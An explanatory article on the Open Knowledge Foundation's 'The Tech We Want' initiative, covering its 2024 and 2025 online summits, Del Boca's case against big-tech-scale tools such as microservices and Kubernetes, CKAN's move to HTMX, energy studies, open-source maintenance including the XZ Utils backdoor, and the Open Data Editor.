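# The Tech We Want: the Open Knowledge Foundation's case for simple, lasting, community-run technology

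## The initiative and its summits

The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), a non-profit that promotes open data and open-source software, announced its initiative The Tech We Want in August 2024. OKFN's central argument is that software for citizens, public bodies and civil-society groups has become much more complicated and costly than the work requires, and that it could be simple, long-lasting and open instead. OKFN has since run online summits, published guidance and developed its own software under the same name.

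OKFN was founded in 2004 and has its headquarters in Cambridge, England, according to *Renata Avila Pinto*, a profile of its chief executive by the French research centre CIS. By "open knowledge" the foundation means content, information or data that anyone may use, reuse and share. Its best-known product is probably CKAN, the software on which many governments run their open data portals. OKFN's page *We are open advocates* describes a staff of 15 to 20 people across the world who combine charitable work with paid services. OKFN's *Board Meeting Minutes, December 2024* record that a presentation of The Tech We Want led straight into a discussion of growth, because OKFN was "not sustainable on grants alone". The initiative is therefore both a campaign and a description of what OKFN sells, and most accounts of how well it has gone come from OKFN, which has a stake in its success.

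### The launch

On 27 August 2024 the Open Knowledge Foundation presented The Tech We Want as a series of activities, beginning with a summit that October. It wrote that technology had adopted a "complex, wasteful, and expensive approach" and that affordable, lasting software had become rare "even in the open movement". Criticism of the open movement is unusual from an open-source organisation, since most of their complaints are about proprietary software. An open licence lets anyone read, change and share a program's code, but it doesn't make the program cheap to run, and a town council can easily end up with free software that it cannot afford to maintain. The foundation gave no figures for how common this is or what it costs.

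OKFN's complaint is environmental as well as financial. On its project page, *The Tech We Want*, OKFN stresses the energy, fresh water and minerals that wasteful software consumes, and says it is time to give developers evidence about the ecological effects of their choices. Ávila used similar language when she proposed a 60-minute roundtable workshop for the 2024 Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. She wanted participants to discuss whether open digital infrastructure could abandon resource-hungry development frameworks, and whether a different model for the public sector could still work with commercial products. She also promised "fact based evidence" for changing course. The *Annual Report, 2024* (2025) lists the forum among the places where OKFN contributed that year but does not mention the workshop, so it is unclear whether it took place.

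Ávila leads OKFN, but the foundation credits the initiative to Patricio Del Boca, an information systems engineer who became OKFN's technical lead in 2024. OKFN's introduction to an interview with him, *Patricio Del Boca* (2025), describes developing The Tech We Want as one of his most important recent contributions. Del Boca is a core developer of CKAN and co-founded Open Data Córdoba, a civic group in Argentina. He came up with the initiative's technical argument, that ordinary organisations copy tools made for companies with billions of users.

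Ávila wrote her own statement, "Towards a knowledge society through the technologies we want", later, at the end of 2024, as a *CEO Reflection Ahead of 2025*. OKFN links to it from the project page, where it can look like a founding text. She contrasts the experimental internet of OKFN's early years with a present in which a few opaque corporations control most connected devices. (She puts the number of people online at OKFN's founding below ten million, but in 2004 it was several hundred million.) The technology she wants is open, long-lasting, resilient, affordable, "good enough to solve people's problems", sustainable and democratically governed. Democratic governance is new here, since the August announcement was about how developers conceive, write and deploy software and did not address who should control it.

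By then the initiative had also become OKFN's strategy. In *Looking back on 2024 and looking ahead to 2025* (2024), the foundation planned four lines of work for the coming year under the initiative's name: a framework for ethical technology, open tools, governance models that keep communities involved, and OKFN's own use of open technology.

### The October 2024 summit

The Tech We Want Online Summit took place on 17 and 18 October 2024, with panels and keynotes on the first day and demonstrations on the second. OKFN had no specific funding for the summit and relied on 13 partner organisations, including the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains a standard for open software, data and content that serve the public.

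The opening panel was about politics. In the programme, *The Tech We Want Online Summit*, OKFN argued that citizens had been patching a broken system since Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance, and it asked whether technical and political efforts could combine to go in another direction. According to OKFN's summary, *The Tech We Want is Political*, the panel focused on public investment, international cooperation and Africa's digital transformation strategy for 2020–2030. A second panel was about maintaining software after its launch. OKFN's summary, *The Tech We Want is Built and Maintained with Care* (2024), reports that the speakers described burnout, little recognition and too little money.

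The third panel asked whether any form of development suits both people and the planet, and avoids a choice between tales of disaster and greenwashing. OKFN recorded two different answers in *The Tech We Want is Sustainable for People and the Planet* (2024). Christoph Becker, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that energy efficiency is not enough and asked for simple technology that people can repair and that supports local economies. Fieke Jansen of the Critical Infrastructure Lab argued that the internet's infrastructure rests on exploitation and violence, and called for a reparative and redistributive approach. OKFN reports that the panel converged on "systemic change", but that phrase is broad enough to cover both answers. A programmer can act on Becker's answer when choosing tools, but it is much less clear how a programmer should act on Jansen's.

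The fourth panel consisted of people who make open alternatives. OKFN asked them how to gain an advantage in a highly specialised industry. According to its summary, *We are Making the Tech We Want*, much of the answer was about the cost of technical talent and the search for new ways to fund projects. The fifth panel, held in Spanish, included officials from the province of Córdoba in Argentina and from the Dominican Republic. Its topics were how to balance the public interest with efficiency, how to attract developers to government, and how to keep digital public infrastructure (the shared systems, such as identity or payments, that public services rely on) simple and secure.

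The day had two keynotes. Mishi Choudhary, founder of the Software Freedom Law Centre in India, spoke on openness and software freedom. OKFN billed her talk as a case that accessible technology requires both, especially in the global south, because people can adapt free software to local needs and depend less on expensive proprietary systems. Fernanda Campagnucci, a former head of Open Knowledge Brazil, then joined her in conversation.

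The event mostly brought together people who already agreed with the initiative. Every outside speaker on the first and fourth panels came from one of the partner organisations. According to a preview by the open-source news site FOSS Force, *Doctorow and the ‘Enshitternet’* (2024), the panellists came mainly from non-profit and educational bodies. No speaker from a large technology company was on the programme, so nobody was there to argue from experience that complexity is sometimes justified.

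### Doctorow's keynote

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and activist, closed the first day with the talk "Disenshittify or die!" He coined the word "enshittification" for the decay of online platforms, and the American Dialect Society chose it as its 2023 word of the year. He had given a talk with the same main title that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and his text of that earlier talk presents the argument at length.

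According to Doctorow (2024) in *Disenshittify or Die*, a platform begins by treating its users well while making it hard for them to leave. It then makes the service worse for them to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers, who also become dependent on it. Finally, it takes the value from both groups and leaves just enough to keep them there. Digital services are well suited to this because a company can change prices, search rankings or pay at any moment, and differently for each person.

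Doctorow argues that four constraints used to deter companies from treating people badly, and that those constraints failed. Greed cannot explain the timing, since companies also wanted profits twenty years ago.

He discusses competition first. Facebook was losing users to Instagram, so in 2012 it bought the company, which had only 13 employees, for a billion dollars, and the US authorities allowed the deal. The loss of competition weakened regulation, because a handful of giant companies can agree on a story to tell officials and can outspend them. He says that for 12 years, IBM spent more each year on lawyers for one antitrust case than the Justice Department's antitrust division spent on lawyers for all its cases.

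Interoperability, the ability of other people's software to work with a product, had let users defend themselves. In an essay from early 2024, Doctorow wrote that if a company makes a service more obnoxious, for example, some users will install an ad blocker, and the company will permanently lose its advertising revenue from them. The fourth constraint was the workforce. Few technology workers belonged to unions, but they were scarce, and those who objected to making a product worse could easily find another job.

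Doctorow and OKFN shared a stage, but their arguments overlap only in part. Doctorow explains why companies with power over their users abuse it. OKFN had complained in August that developers, including well-meaning ones, choose tools too heavy for the job. Simplicity alone doesn't protect users, since a small program can still trap them, and the supplier of a complex one may treat them decently if they are free to leave. The arguments connect where simplicity makes software easier to leave. If a small team can run a piece of software and move it elsewhere, the supplier has less power over that team, so simplicity can achieve some of what Doctorow wants from competition and interoperability.

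### Demonstrations and attendance

The second day featured 15 demonstrations, mostly of outside projects that had answered an open call. OKFN showed its own Open Data Editor, a desktop application for finding errors in tables. Several of the other projects closely fit the kind of technology the initiative describes. Zettlr, a text editor for academics, works on plain files on the user's computer and collects no usage data. A team from Kyrgyzstan presented low-cost weather stations for mountain terrain. Open Terms Archive, from France, records companies' terms of service several times a day and highlights changes so that journalists and regulators can follow them.

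Two of the demonstrations covered large systems that are harder to call simple. MOSIP is a platform on which countries build national identity systems, and its developers counted more than 20 countries at some stage of adopting it. Simpler Grants.gov is an effort to modernise the website through which the US government awards $500 billion in grants a year. Like Zettlr, both have open code and a public purpose, so OKFN seems to have selected for openness at least as much as for simplicity.

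Afterwards the Open Knowledge Foundation counted 43 speakers from 23 countries, 14 hours of streaming and 711 "participants". The number of speakers agrees with the programme: 28 people on the first day and one presenter for each demonstration, with six OKFN staff among them. (There may have been one more. IT for Change's *The Tech We Want Summit*, a partner's record of the political panel, includes Simona Levi of the digital rights group Xnet, whom OKFN leaves out.)

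The audience figure is less certain. Six days before the summit, OKFN reported more than 400 registrations in *The Tech We Want Summit* (2024), and its later write-ups of the panels mention "700+ registered people". So 711 is probably the number who signed up, and many people who sign up for a free online event don't attend. One participating project, semanticClimate, reported "more than 50 participants". That might be the attendance at a single session, which wouldn't contradict OKFN, but nobody has published a count of how many people watched. Ávila told the board in December that the summit had been a great success with many attendees, but the minutes contain no number.

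### The manifesto

OKFN also hoped to produce a manifesto. Its August announcement linked to a shared Google document where people could collaborate on the text, and OKFN planned to present the first draft at an informal meeting in the last session of the summit. It wanted the manifesto to be "as diverse an expression of tech workers' voices as possible".

No final text of the manifesto can be found. OKFN does not mention it in its annual report for 2024 or its review of 2025, and it was not on the project page as of September 2026. OKFN's write-ups of the summit do not reproduce the draft's wording either, so it is unknown which principles, if any, the contributors agreed on. The nearest substitutes are Ávila's list of qualities and a field guide to building technology with communities, which OKFN announced in *Our new field guide* (2025). The first is the work of the chief executive and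 the second draws on her staff's experience, which is awkward for an initiative that asks for democratic governance.

### Later events

The initiative's next two events covered narrower subjects. In January 2025 OKFN held a retrospective on the role of technology in the elections of 2024, when an unusual number of countries voted. In March it held a three-hour online meeting with the users and maintainers of Frictionless Data, its decade-old collection of open standards and tools for describing and checking datasets. The meeting was about the project's future, and OKFN used it to assess the project against the initiative's new principles. OKFN's posts from the day, which survive in home.social's *#thetechwewant* feed, mention a talk on biomedical data sharing at the University of Chicago and another on using metadata to describe and test measurements of glacier loss.

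The larger change was in the audience OKFN invited to its second online summit, The Tech People Want, on 8 and 9 July 2025. It had addressed its 2024 invitation especially to developers, engineers and specialists in programming languages, although that year's programme carried the caption "Building technology for technologists is NOT the tech we want". In *Join us at The Tech People Want Summit* (2025), it invited project managers, communicators, advocates and people who work with data but do not write code. They were to discuss why supposedly simple tools often aren't, and how to choose or demand systems that last without constant upgrades. In the programme, *The Tech People Want Online Summit*, OKFN compared over-engineered tools to taking a plane for a trip that could be made by bicycle.

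The Open Knowledge Foundation (2025) reported 34 speakers from 19 countries and "hundreds of participants", a less exact figure than the year before. One panel, with speakers from the social network Mastodon and the repair group The Restart Project, discussed simple tools that help communities organise. Another was about using AI without giving up one's data. Frank Karlitschek, who founded the file-sharing and collaboration company Nextcloud, gave a keynote on alternatives to the handful of corporations that control most servers. Jaya Klara Brekke gave the closing keynote. She works at Nym, a company that builds mixnets, which are networks that pass messages through several relays to hide who is talking to whom. Mixnets are complex, and she argued for them on the grounds of privacy and who holds power over a network. As in 2024, OKFN gave prominence to an argument about control that is not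 necessarily connected to simplicity.

The Open Knowledge Foundation wrote in its review of 2025 that its "umbrella initiative" had taken off in public discourse, but gave no measure of this. As of September 2026, the project page listed no further events.

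## The case against building every system for Big Tech scale

Patricio Del Boca gave the initiative's technical argument its fullest form in April 2025, in an interview with the Open Knowledge Foundation. He leaves aside the products that the largest technology companies sell and talks about the tools that their engineers built for their own use, many of which the companies later released as open source. His argument goes roughly like this:

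1. A few companies had to serve billions of people, and they built tools for that problem.
2. Other developers adopted the tools without having the problem.
3. Ordinary software therefore costs more, wastes more resources and depends more on suppliers.
4. Simpler tools would do for most tasks.

He compares the result to buying a 4×4 that can pull a tractor out of the mud and then using it to carry shopping.

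### Who has the problem

The largest companies clearly faced unusual problems. Google wanted to index the entire web, and Netflix and YouTube had to store and send terabytes of video. Del Boca names microservices and Kubernetes among the tools that came out of this period. Microservices are small programs that together make up one application, each running separately and exchanging messages with the others over a network. Kubernetes is software, originally from Google, that starts such programs on a group of machines, restarts them when they fail and can run more copies when demand rises.

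His list also includes indexing engines and APIs, which is odd. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another, and an organisation of any size might need one. OKFN's CKAN has an API so that outside programs can fetch data from a portal. CKAN's *Changelog* (2026) lists many changes to that API and includes upgrade notes for Solr, the indexing engine CKAN uses for search. The argument is therefore much stronger against some of the tools on his list than against others.

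In a Gartner survey of practitioners cited in *Energy Efficiency in Microservice Architectures* (O'Dea, Capuano and colleagues, 2026), 74% said their organisations already used microservices and another 23% said they planned to. These figures don't show that most of those organisations had no need for microservices. Del Boca says that only 5% of technology companies had the problems these tools solve, and later speaks of the problems of "the 1%", but he gives no source for either number. In another interview with the Open Knowledge Foundation (2025), Andrés Vázquez, a senior developer there, remembers concluding at a meeting that tools available for decades could solve more than 90% of one city's technological problems. Both men probably use their percentages to mean "nearly all".

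Del Boca's explanation of why developers adopted the tools is weaker. It cites novelty, marketing and the fear of missing a wave of innovation, but O'Dea and colleagues report other motives, including easier maintenance and more autonomy for teams. When an application is split into separate services, each team can change and release its own part without waiting for the others. A company with hundreds of programmers might want that even if it has few visitors, though a council with two programmers would gain very little. O'Dea and colleagues also mention organisations that went back to a single program because microservices were too complex to operate or maintain, which supports Del Boca.

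A council whose portal gets, say, 50,000 page views a day doesn't need tools built for billions of users. Its portal serves about 0.6 pages a second on average, or 6 a second when traffic is ten times the average. If each page view led to five requests that the program had to work on, the peak would still be only about 30 requests a second. In *How Does Microservice Granularity Impact Energy Consumption and Performance?*, Zhao, De Matteis and Bogner (2025) sent between 40 and 400 requests a second to a small demonstration system for a veterinary clinic, which ran on one server. With all its functions merged into a single service, the system took about 76 milliseconds to respond on average, excluding outliers. Their server was powerful, with 378 GB of memory, and one badly written database query can slow down any site.

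Traffic is not the only thing that matters, however. If the council has one server and it fails, the portal is gone until someone repairs it, whereas Kubernetes can restart the programs on another machine. The council may well accept a day without its open data portal, but it would hardly accept a day without the system that handles emergency calls. (A second server and regular backups would provide some of the same protection with less to learn.)

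### One search filter, two designs

A resident visits the same imaginary portal and wants to see only transport datasets, so she ticks a box next to the search results.

Many modern sites do this with a JavaScript application fed by an API. On the resident's first visit, her browser downloads a program, often built with a framework such as React, that draws the whole interface. When she ticks the box, the program sends a request to the council's API. The server looks up the matching datasets and returns them as JSON, a text format for data that contains no layout. The program then turns the JSON into HTML, the language of web pages, and replaces the old list. The council has to maintain one program on the server, another in the browser and an agreed format for the data that passes between them.

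HTMX, one of the two tools that Del Boca recommends, is a small JavaScript library that leaves most of this work to the server. As htmx's *Documentation* explains, a developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML element to specify what triggers a request, where it goes and which part of the page the response replaces. Here the tick box's attributes would give the address of the search and the name of the results list. When the resident ticks the box, HTMX sends the request. The server looks up the same datasets but returns a fragment of finished HTML, which HTMX puts in place of the old list. The rest of the page stays the same, and the council's developers can do nearly all the work in the language they already use on the server.

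Del Boca also recommends Ruby on Rails, a framework from 2004 for building complete web applications that generate their HTML on the server. He likes it because one developer can handle both the server and the interface.

Carvalho, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *BRHC*, tested something very similar to the search filter. They built three versions of a sample application and timed a search for pet owners by surname.

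| Version | Average time | Data per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server sends a whole new page | 595 ms | 3.85 KB |
| Server sends a fragment of HTML | 166 ms | 3.80 KB |
| React with a JSON API | 695 ms | 181.55 KB |

The fragment was much faster, but the result calls for caution. The researchers were testing their own approach, which uses Datastar, a library similar to HTMX. Their fragment version searched as soon as the user typed, while the other two waited for a click. The test also included opening the page, which takes longer with React because the browser has to download the program first. Someone who ran twenty searches in one visit would normally download it only once, so the difference per search would be smaller.

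Sending the fragment instead of a whole new page also saved hardly any data, because the test pages were tiny. The saving can be much larger on heavier pages. *The Last APK* (2026) reports that HTMX fragments reduced the data sent by 91–94% in a university campus system.

The best evidence on development costs comes from case studies that HTMX's own developers collected and *The Case for HTML First Web Development* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) summarises. One company spent two months moving its product from React to HTMX and ended up with 67% less code and 96% fewer JavaScript dependencies. Fewer dependencies means fewer outside packages that can change or break, so this result is also relevant to Del Boca's worry about dependence. Another company moved to HTMX from a different technology, and its bug reports fell from about five a week to one. These effects are large, but people whose migration failed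 are less likely to send their story to the HTMX project.

Vepsäläinen also describes why Gumroad, which makes software for selling digital products, decided against HTMX. It needed a very interactive interface and wanted the ready-made components available for established frameworks. He thinks HTMX's benefits are clearest for sites that mostly present content. A page also needs the server for every interaction that HTMX handles, so HTMX is a poor choice where connections often fail. The campus system in *The Last APK* had no offline capability, while a native Android application could have had it. This matters for some of the people OKFN wants to help. But most of what a council puts online is forms, lists and search pages, and for those Del Boca's claim that simpler tools are enough looks right.

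### What changed in CKAN 2.11

Del Boca had an example from OKFN's own work on CKAN. On 21 August 2024, six days before OKFN announced The Tech We Want, the Open Knowledge Foundation (2024) published his account of CKAN 2.11. He wrote that over the previous five years people had often proposed to "modernise" CKAN by splitting it into microservices or rewriting its interface in React or a similar framework. During work on version 2.11, a proposal to separate the interface from the server started a debate. Del Boca and others feared this would add more complexity than an open-source community could handle.

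CKAN's technical team instead tested keeping the existing architecture and adding HTMX. Volunteers needed only a couple of weeks to integrate it, begin reworking the interface and write documentation. Del Boca considers the hypothesis proven. The experiment showed that the team could add HTMX with little effort, but nobody built the rival design, so the two have not been compared.

The visible change in 2.11 was modest. CKAN's *Creating dynamic user interfaces with htmx* uses the button for following a dataset as its main example. When a user clicks it, the server returns only the box with the button and follower count, and the rest of the page does not reload. The developers had not yet converted all of CKAN's page templates. Search filters, the case described above, did not change until version 2.12, which CKAN (2026) released on 26 August 2026 with a new HTMX-based theme that portals can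 switch on. In a post about the new interface, CKAN promises faster searches and lower server costs, but gives no measurements of either.

HTMX also doesn't solve CKAN's bigger problem, which is that it is hard to install. Vázquez admits that CKAN needs several internal services to run, and that some governments wanted to use it but couldn't and chose something else. OKFN is discussing a "CKAN Lite" that an organisation could set up almost at the press of a button. Del Boca says CKAN's architecture has barely changed in 17 years, so recent Silicon Valley fashions can't have made it hard to install. Some software is complicated because it has many features and a long history, and a campaign against copying Google won't do much to simplify it.

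### The environmental claim

On its project page, the Open Knowledge Foundation promises developers ecological evidence, but the page contains no measurements, and the foundation does not appear to have published any for the energy use of CKAN or its other tools. The move to HTMX would have been a good opportunity to measure this by running the same searches on the old and new interfaces and comparing the electricity used.

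Zhao and colleagues measured some of this in an experiment. Dividing the veterinary system from one service into four increased its energy use by 4%. In a larger system for selling train tickets, going from ten services to 40 increased energy use by 13%. The version with 20 services used the most, 27% more than the version with ten, probably because heavy traffic overwhelmed a few badly divided services. These results support Del Boca in general, but the effect was smallest in the small system, which is the kind he mostly wants to simplify. A council that avoids microservices might therefore save very little electricity, even if it saves a lot of staff time.

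But the experiment didn't cover traffic as light as the imaginary council's, which averages about 3 requests a second if each page view leads to five requests. At that level, most of the electricity goes on keeping machines switched on, so a group of servers would probably compare worse with a single small one.

Microservices can also save energy. Rowley and Elhabbash (2026), in *When Do Microservices Save Energy?*, ran four environmental simulations both as single programs and as microservices. The two smaller simulations used more energy as microservices, but the largest used less when its services waited for messages instead of repeatedly checking for work. When the researchers changed some settings and reran only the affected steps, the microservice version used 41% less energy over 20 reruns than the single program, but took about six times as long. Much of that saving presumably came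 from storing intermediate results, which a single program can also do. The researchers estimated energy from processor use on a laptop, and simulations are quite different from websites.

*A Comprehensive Experimentation Framework for Energy-Efficient Design of Cloud-Native Applications* (Werner, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) cites a prediction that merging microservices into a single program would reduce overhead but make the system less modular. *On the Effectiveness of Microservices Tactics and Patterns to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which microservices did better on energy. O'Dea and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found that researchers often rely on model estimates, so precise percentages deserve some scepticism.

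There is less evidence about users' devices. *EcoAssist* (2026) cites research in which replacing interactive JavaScript components with static ones saved about 5% of energy across real web pages. The saving is real but far smaller than the "massive environmental cost" OKFN attributes to complex software.

Del Boca's preference for local hardware is more doubtful. He points out that a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, now has as much processing power as many servers had twenty years ago, and concludes that most applications no longer need the cloud. He may be right about capacity, but Werner and colleagues note that the cloud can save energy because customers share machines and can use more or fewer of them as demand changes. A server in a council's basement draws power all day, even when nobody is using it, and large data centres usually spend less electricity on cooling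 for each computation. A Raspberry Pi needs only a few watts, so it might still use less energy for a very small site, but Del Boca offers no comparison. The council would also need somebody to make backups, replace broken parts and install security updates promptly. CKAN 2.12 alone resolved eight security advisories.

At the October 2024 summit, the panel on sustainability questioned whether efficiency was the right goal. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, Christoph Becker wanted simple technology, the "bicycle" of the tech world, and several speakers argued that governments should regulate what happens to hardware at the end of its life and invest in renewable technology. Fieke Jansen has since made her position more explicit in *What are we sustaining, the internet or the planet?* (2025), which argues for questioning the growth of the internet itself as well as its efficiency.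 If the number of websites, videos and data centres keeps growing, that growth soon cancels out a saving of 4% or even 13% per request.

The panel's interest in hardware also points to a gap in the evidence, because OKFN's complaint covers water and minerals but these studies are about energy. Software affects mineral use mainly through the machines people buy to run it. If lighter programs kept an old laptop usable for another three years, that might matter more than the electricity they saved, but OKFN has no figures on this either.

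### Del Boca's remedies

Lucas Pretti, who interviewed Del Boca for OKFN, asked whether over-engineering should be regulated or taxed, citing a vote in Paris to charge more for parking SUVs. Del Boca did not address taxes, but he wants states to regulate pre-sales and vendor lock-in. Pre-sales is the work suppliers do to win over a customer before a purchase, which he calls nothing more than lobbying. Vendor lock-in is when a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost. He doesn't say what the rules should be. A rule on pre-sales would be hard to write, because officials have to talk to suppliers to find out what exists before they can ask for bids. Lock-in is easier to deal with, since a contract can require the supplier to hand over all data in an open format.

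Del Boca also suggests that governments use free software, for reasons of sovereignty and security as well as technology. This would weaken suppliers' hold, which also concerns Doctorow, but it wouldn't do much about over-engineering. Kubernetes and React are both free software, and Del Boca says the tools he blames ended up as open source.

Del Boca concedes that only proprietary products work for some problems, and that some proprietary products are better than the open ones because they reached the market first and attracted more investment. A strict requirement for free software would need exceptions, and suppliers would have an incentive to argue that their products deserved one.

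The last remedy, changing developers' habits, is the only one that deals directly with their choice of tools. Del Boca sees encouraging signs in HTMX and in the return of tools that let one person build a whole product. He may underestimate the incentives against this change. If employers ask for experience with React and Kubernetes, programmers have good reason to use them at work even where they aren't needed, and managers may find it easier to hire people who know them.

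AI could strengthen or weaken the case for simple tools. Carvalho and colleagues worry that AI coding tools let people generate web applications quickly, without much thought for complexity or long-term maintenance. Simple tools would then matter more, because a small team has to understand whatever the AI has written. But if AI can also maintain a complicated application cheaply, the council loses one of its main reasons to avoid one.

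## Maintenance, openness and community control

A council that has chosen simple software still needs someone to maintain it, and may want a say in how it changes. Openness, durability and community control are separate properties, though OKFN tends to treat them as one package. Software is open if anyone may inspect and reuse its code, durable if someone can afford to keep maintaining it, and community-controlled if its users share in the decisions.

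Software can be maintained, open or community-controlled without being all three. Microsoft Excel has lasted since 1985, though its code is closed and its users have no vote. MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis made open source software for most of their history, but as *Forms of open source government* (2026) explains, each company controlled its software's copyright, trademark and releases. All four dropped their open licences when their strategy changed, though Elastic and Redis have since offered one again. Users who object can "fork" the software by copying the last open version and developing it themselves. The forks Valkey, from Redis, and OpenTofu, from HashiCorp's Terraform, show that this works, but the people behind them have to replace everything the original company paid for, which a council with two programmers could not do alone.

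Community control doesn't guarantee durability either, because volunteers can run a project themselves and still lack the time to maintain it. The Open Knowledge Foundation reports that speakers on the 2024 summit's maintenance panel compared the work to tending a garden and asked companies as well as open-source communities to share responsibility for it. Web archivists have the same problem. *Sustaining the Infrastructure of Web Archiving* (2026), Library Innovation Lab's account of a conference that year, reports that nearly every institution there relied on the same open tools. The lab's own archiving service, Perma.cc, uses another group's open software to display saved pages. The lab concluded that institutions could no longer treat maintenance as someone else's responsibility.

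### Why Del Boca wants public infrastructure to be open

Digital public infrastructure does not have to be open source, and many governments buy closed systems. In his interview with the Open Knowledge Foundation, Patricio Del Boca argues that all such infrastructure should be open. His first reason is that everyone should have the right to see, use, check and update public infrastructure, just as everyone has the right to enter a public square. His other reasons are practical. Open code makes bidding fairer because no supplier can sell exclusive access to it. Universities, community groups and companies can all build on it. Governments can also share the cost, whereas now hundreds of developers in dozens of companies write the same thing separately.

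The argument about cost is probably the strongest. The comparison with a square is weaker, because the right to enter a square doesn't include the right to rebuild it. A resident can change her own copy of the council's software, but the council decides what runs on its servers. She also can't tell from the published code alone whether the council is running an unmodified version. Openness lets other suppliers compete for the work, but the supplier that wrote the system will usually have an advantage because it knows the system better.

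Del Boca wants software to scale through reuse, with people sharing small programs that work together rather than enlarging one central system until everybody uses it. His example is elections. Every country registers voters, counts votes and publishes results, and he says a small town in Sicily has the same problems as his own province of Córdoba. If a programmer in Córdoba wrote a tool for publishing results by polling station, the Sicilian town could use it with its own list of candidates and its own vote-counting program, as long as both programs used the same data format. Vote-counting programs would be harder to share, because counting ranked votes requires different rules from counting votes for a single candidate.

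Towns that share parts also share any faults in them. When the programmer in Córdoba fixes a security hole, every town has to install the new version, while the operator of a central system can fix it once. But when a central system fails, it fails for everyone at the same time.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Del Boca also argues that openness makes software safer. He says that for every two eyes trying to loot open software, 20 others in the community are trying to make it more secure. His example is an unnamed open encryption technology for banking, in which people quickly found and fixed a bug. XZ Utils is a better-documented test of this claim.

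XZ Utils is a small file-compression package included in nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin had maintained it more or less alone, without pay, and had told users that his mental health limited what he could do. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

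Jia Tan had disguised the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the packages that Linux distributors download, but not in the public repository where reviewers normally read the code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

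The case supports Del Boca on detection and repair. Freund, who didn't work on XZ, could investigate it without permission, and distributors withdrew the bad versions within days of his announcement. But the case counts against him on prevention. Instead of his 20 eyes, XZ had one exhausted volunteer and the attacker, who got in because the project was open to newcomers. Closed code can be attacked this way too. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to a closed product from the company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and nobody noticed for months.

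An open licence lets people inspect code, but somebody needs the time to do it. This also matters for Del Boca's idea of scale, because XZ is the sort of small, reusable part he recommends. As more systems reuse such a part, more of them depend on whoever maintains it.

### Open Data Editor

OKFN's main attempt to apply the initiative's principles is Open Data Editor (ODE), the table-checking application it showed at the 2024 summit. The project page presents it as the first featured tool that OKFN developed on those principles. A council employee could use ODE to check a spreadsheet of bus stops before publishing it, and find problems such as blank rows, missing cells or text in a column of numbers. The checks come from Frictionless Data, which programmers could already use by writing code.

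ODE had an unsuccessful predecessor, try.goodtables.io, a website OKFN released in 2018 where people could upload tables for checking. Users worried about the privacy of their data, and OKFN had concerns about hosting the service. In her account for the Open Knowledge Foundation, ODE's project manager, Sara Petti, says this is why the team wanted a desktop application that worked offline and kept files on the user's computer.

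The team's next mistake was to talk to people from galleries, libraries, archives and museums about their problems without checking with them whether ODE solved them. It turned to its usual technical contacts for testing instead. People had to type commands to install the first trial version, so nobody in the intended audience could give feedback on it. The next version, in October 2023, had too many features and more bugs than expected. Petti says the extra features helped potential funders see what ODE could become. OKFN blames over-engineering mostly on imitation of large companies, but here the need to attract a grant made a non-profit's software more complicated. The slides for Petti's talk, *Open Data Editor* (2024), list "a lot of (great) ideas, but too many for a beta" among the project's bumps in the road.

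With a grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy that supports AI and data projects with a social purpose, OKFN started again with user research in early 2024. It reported on its blog the first ten interviews, with journalists, non-profit staff and others who work with data. The interviewees spent much of their time exploring and cleaning data, some copied tables out of PDFs by hand, and they preferred ordinary spreadsheet programs. The sample was small, but the findings led the team to narrow ODE's purpose in April 2024. ODE had offered ways to work with maps, images, articles, scripts and charts, and the team decided that it should only check tables for errors.

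Removing the rest took months because the features depended on one another. OKFN describes the process in *The Open Data Editor is now ready for the pilot phase* (2024). A survey raised doubts about the word "validate", so the team began replacing technical vocabulary with plainer terms. It also redesigned the interface using Material UI, which OKFN describes as Google's framework. So the initiative's model application relied on the sort of borrowed tool Del Boca warns about, although a ready-made set of buttons and menus is a much smaller commitment than Kubernetes.

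OKFN released the first stable version of the Open Data Editor (ODE) in December 2024. The StoryData team, outside testers of the trial version, had already complained in *Open Data Editor user testing feedback from the StoryData team* (2024) that ODE did not handle different national formats well enough. "1,500" means one and a half in Spain and fifteen hundred in Britain, so a program has to identify which convention a table follows before it can find the errors. StoryData also wanted to download a report of the errors, which it couldn't do. Tzatchkova (2025), a developer on the project, describes ODE in *Working on the Open Data Editor at the Open Knowledge Foundation* as an alternative to OpenRefine, an established data-cleaning program, that is easier to use but has far fewer features.

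The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) says its call for the first group of pilot organisations drew 71 applications from 41 countries. Its keynote *Developing tech with the community* (2025) lists the five it worked with: the City of Zagreb, the Bioinformatics Hub of Kenya, the Demography Project, the French Observatoire des Armements and Open Knowledge Nepal, which is part of OKFN's network. Five more, from Cambodia, Mexico, Ghana, India and South Africa, joined in July 2025 to test an offline AI feature, according to OKFN's *Building AI-Ready Communities* (2025), bringing the total to the ten pilots planned for that year.

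An undated OKFN post in home.social's *#opendataeditor* feed, probably from mid-2025, claims more than 5,000 users. By early 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) wrote of "nearly 10,000 people using the app". It didn't explain how it counted them, and for a program that works offline, downloads are much easier to count than regular users. The Digital Public Goods Alliance recognised ODE as a digital public good in September 2025. In *Open Data Editor* (2026), it repeats OKFN's estimate of 500 people trained and says that organisations report saving time and improving their data. Its *Open Data Editor* (2025) register entry lists the Government of Spain among the users, but the list is self-reported. datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, also describes the training and the pilots. This evidence suggests that ODE is useful to some small organisations, but it doesn't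 show how many people kept using it or whether they found more errors than they would have with OpenRefine or a spreadsheet.

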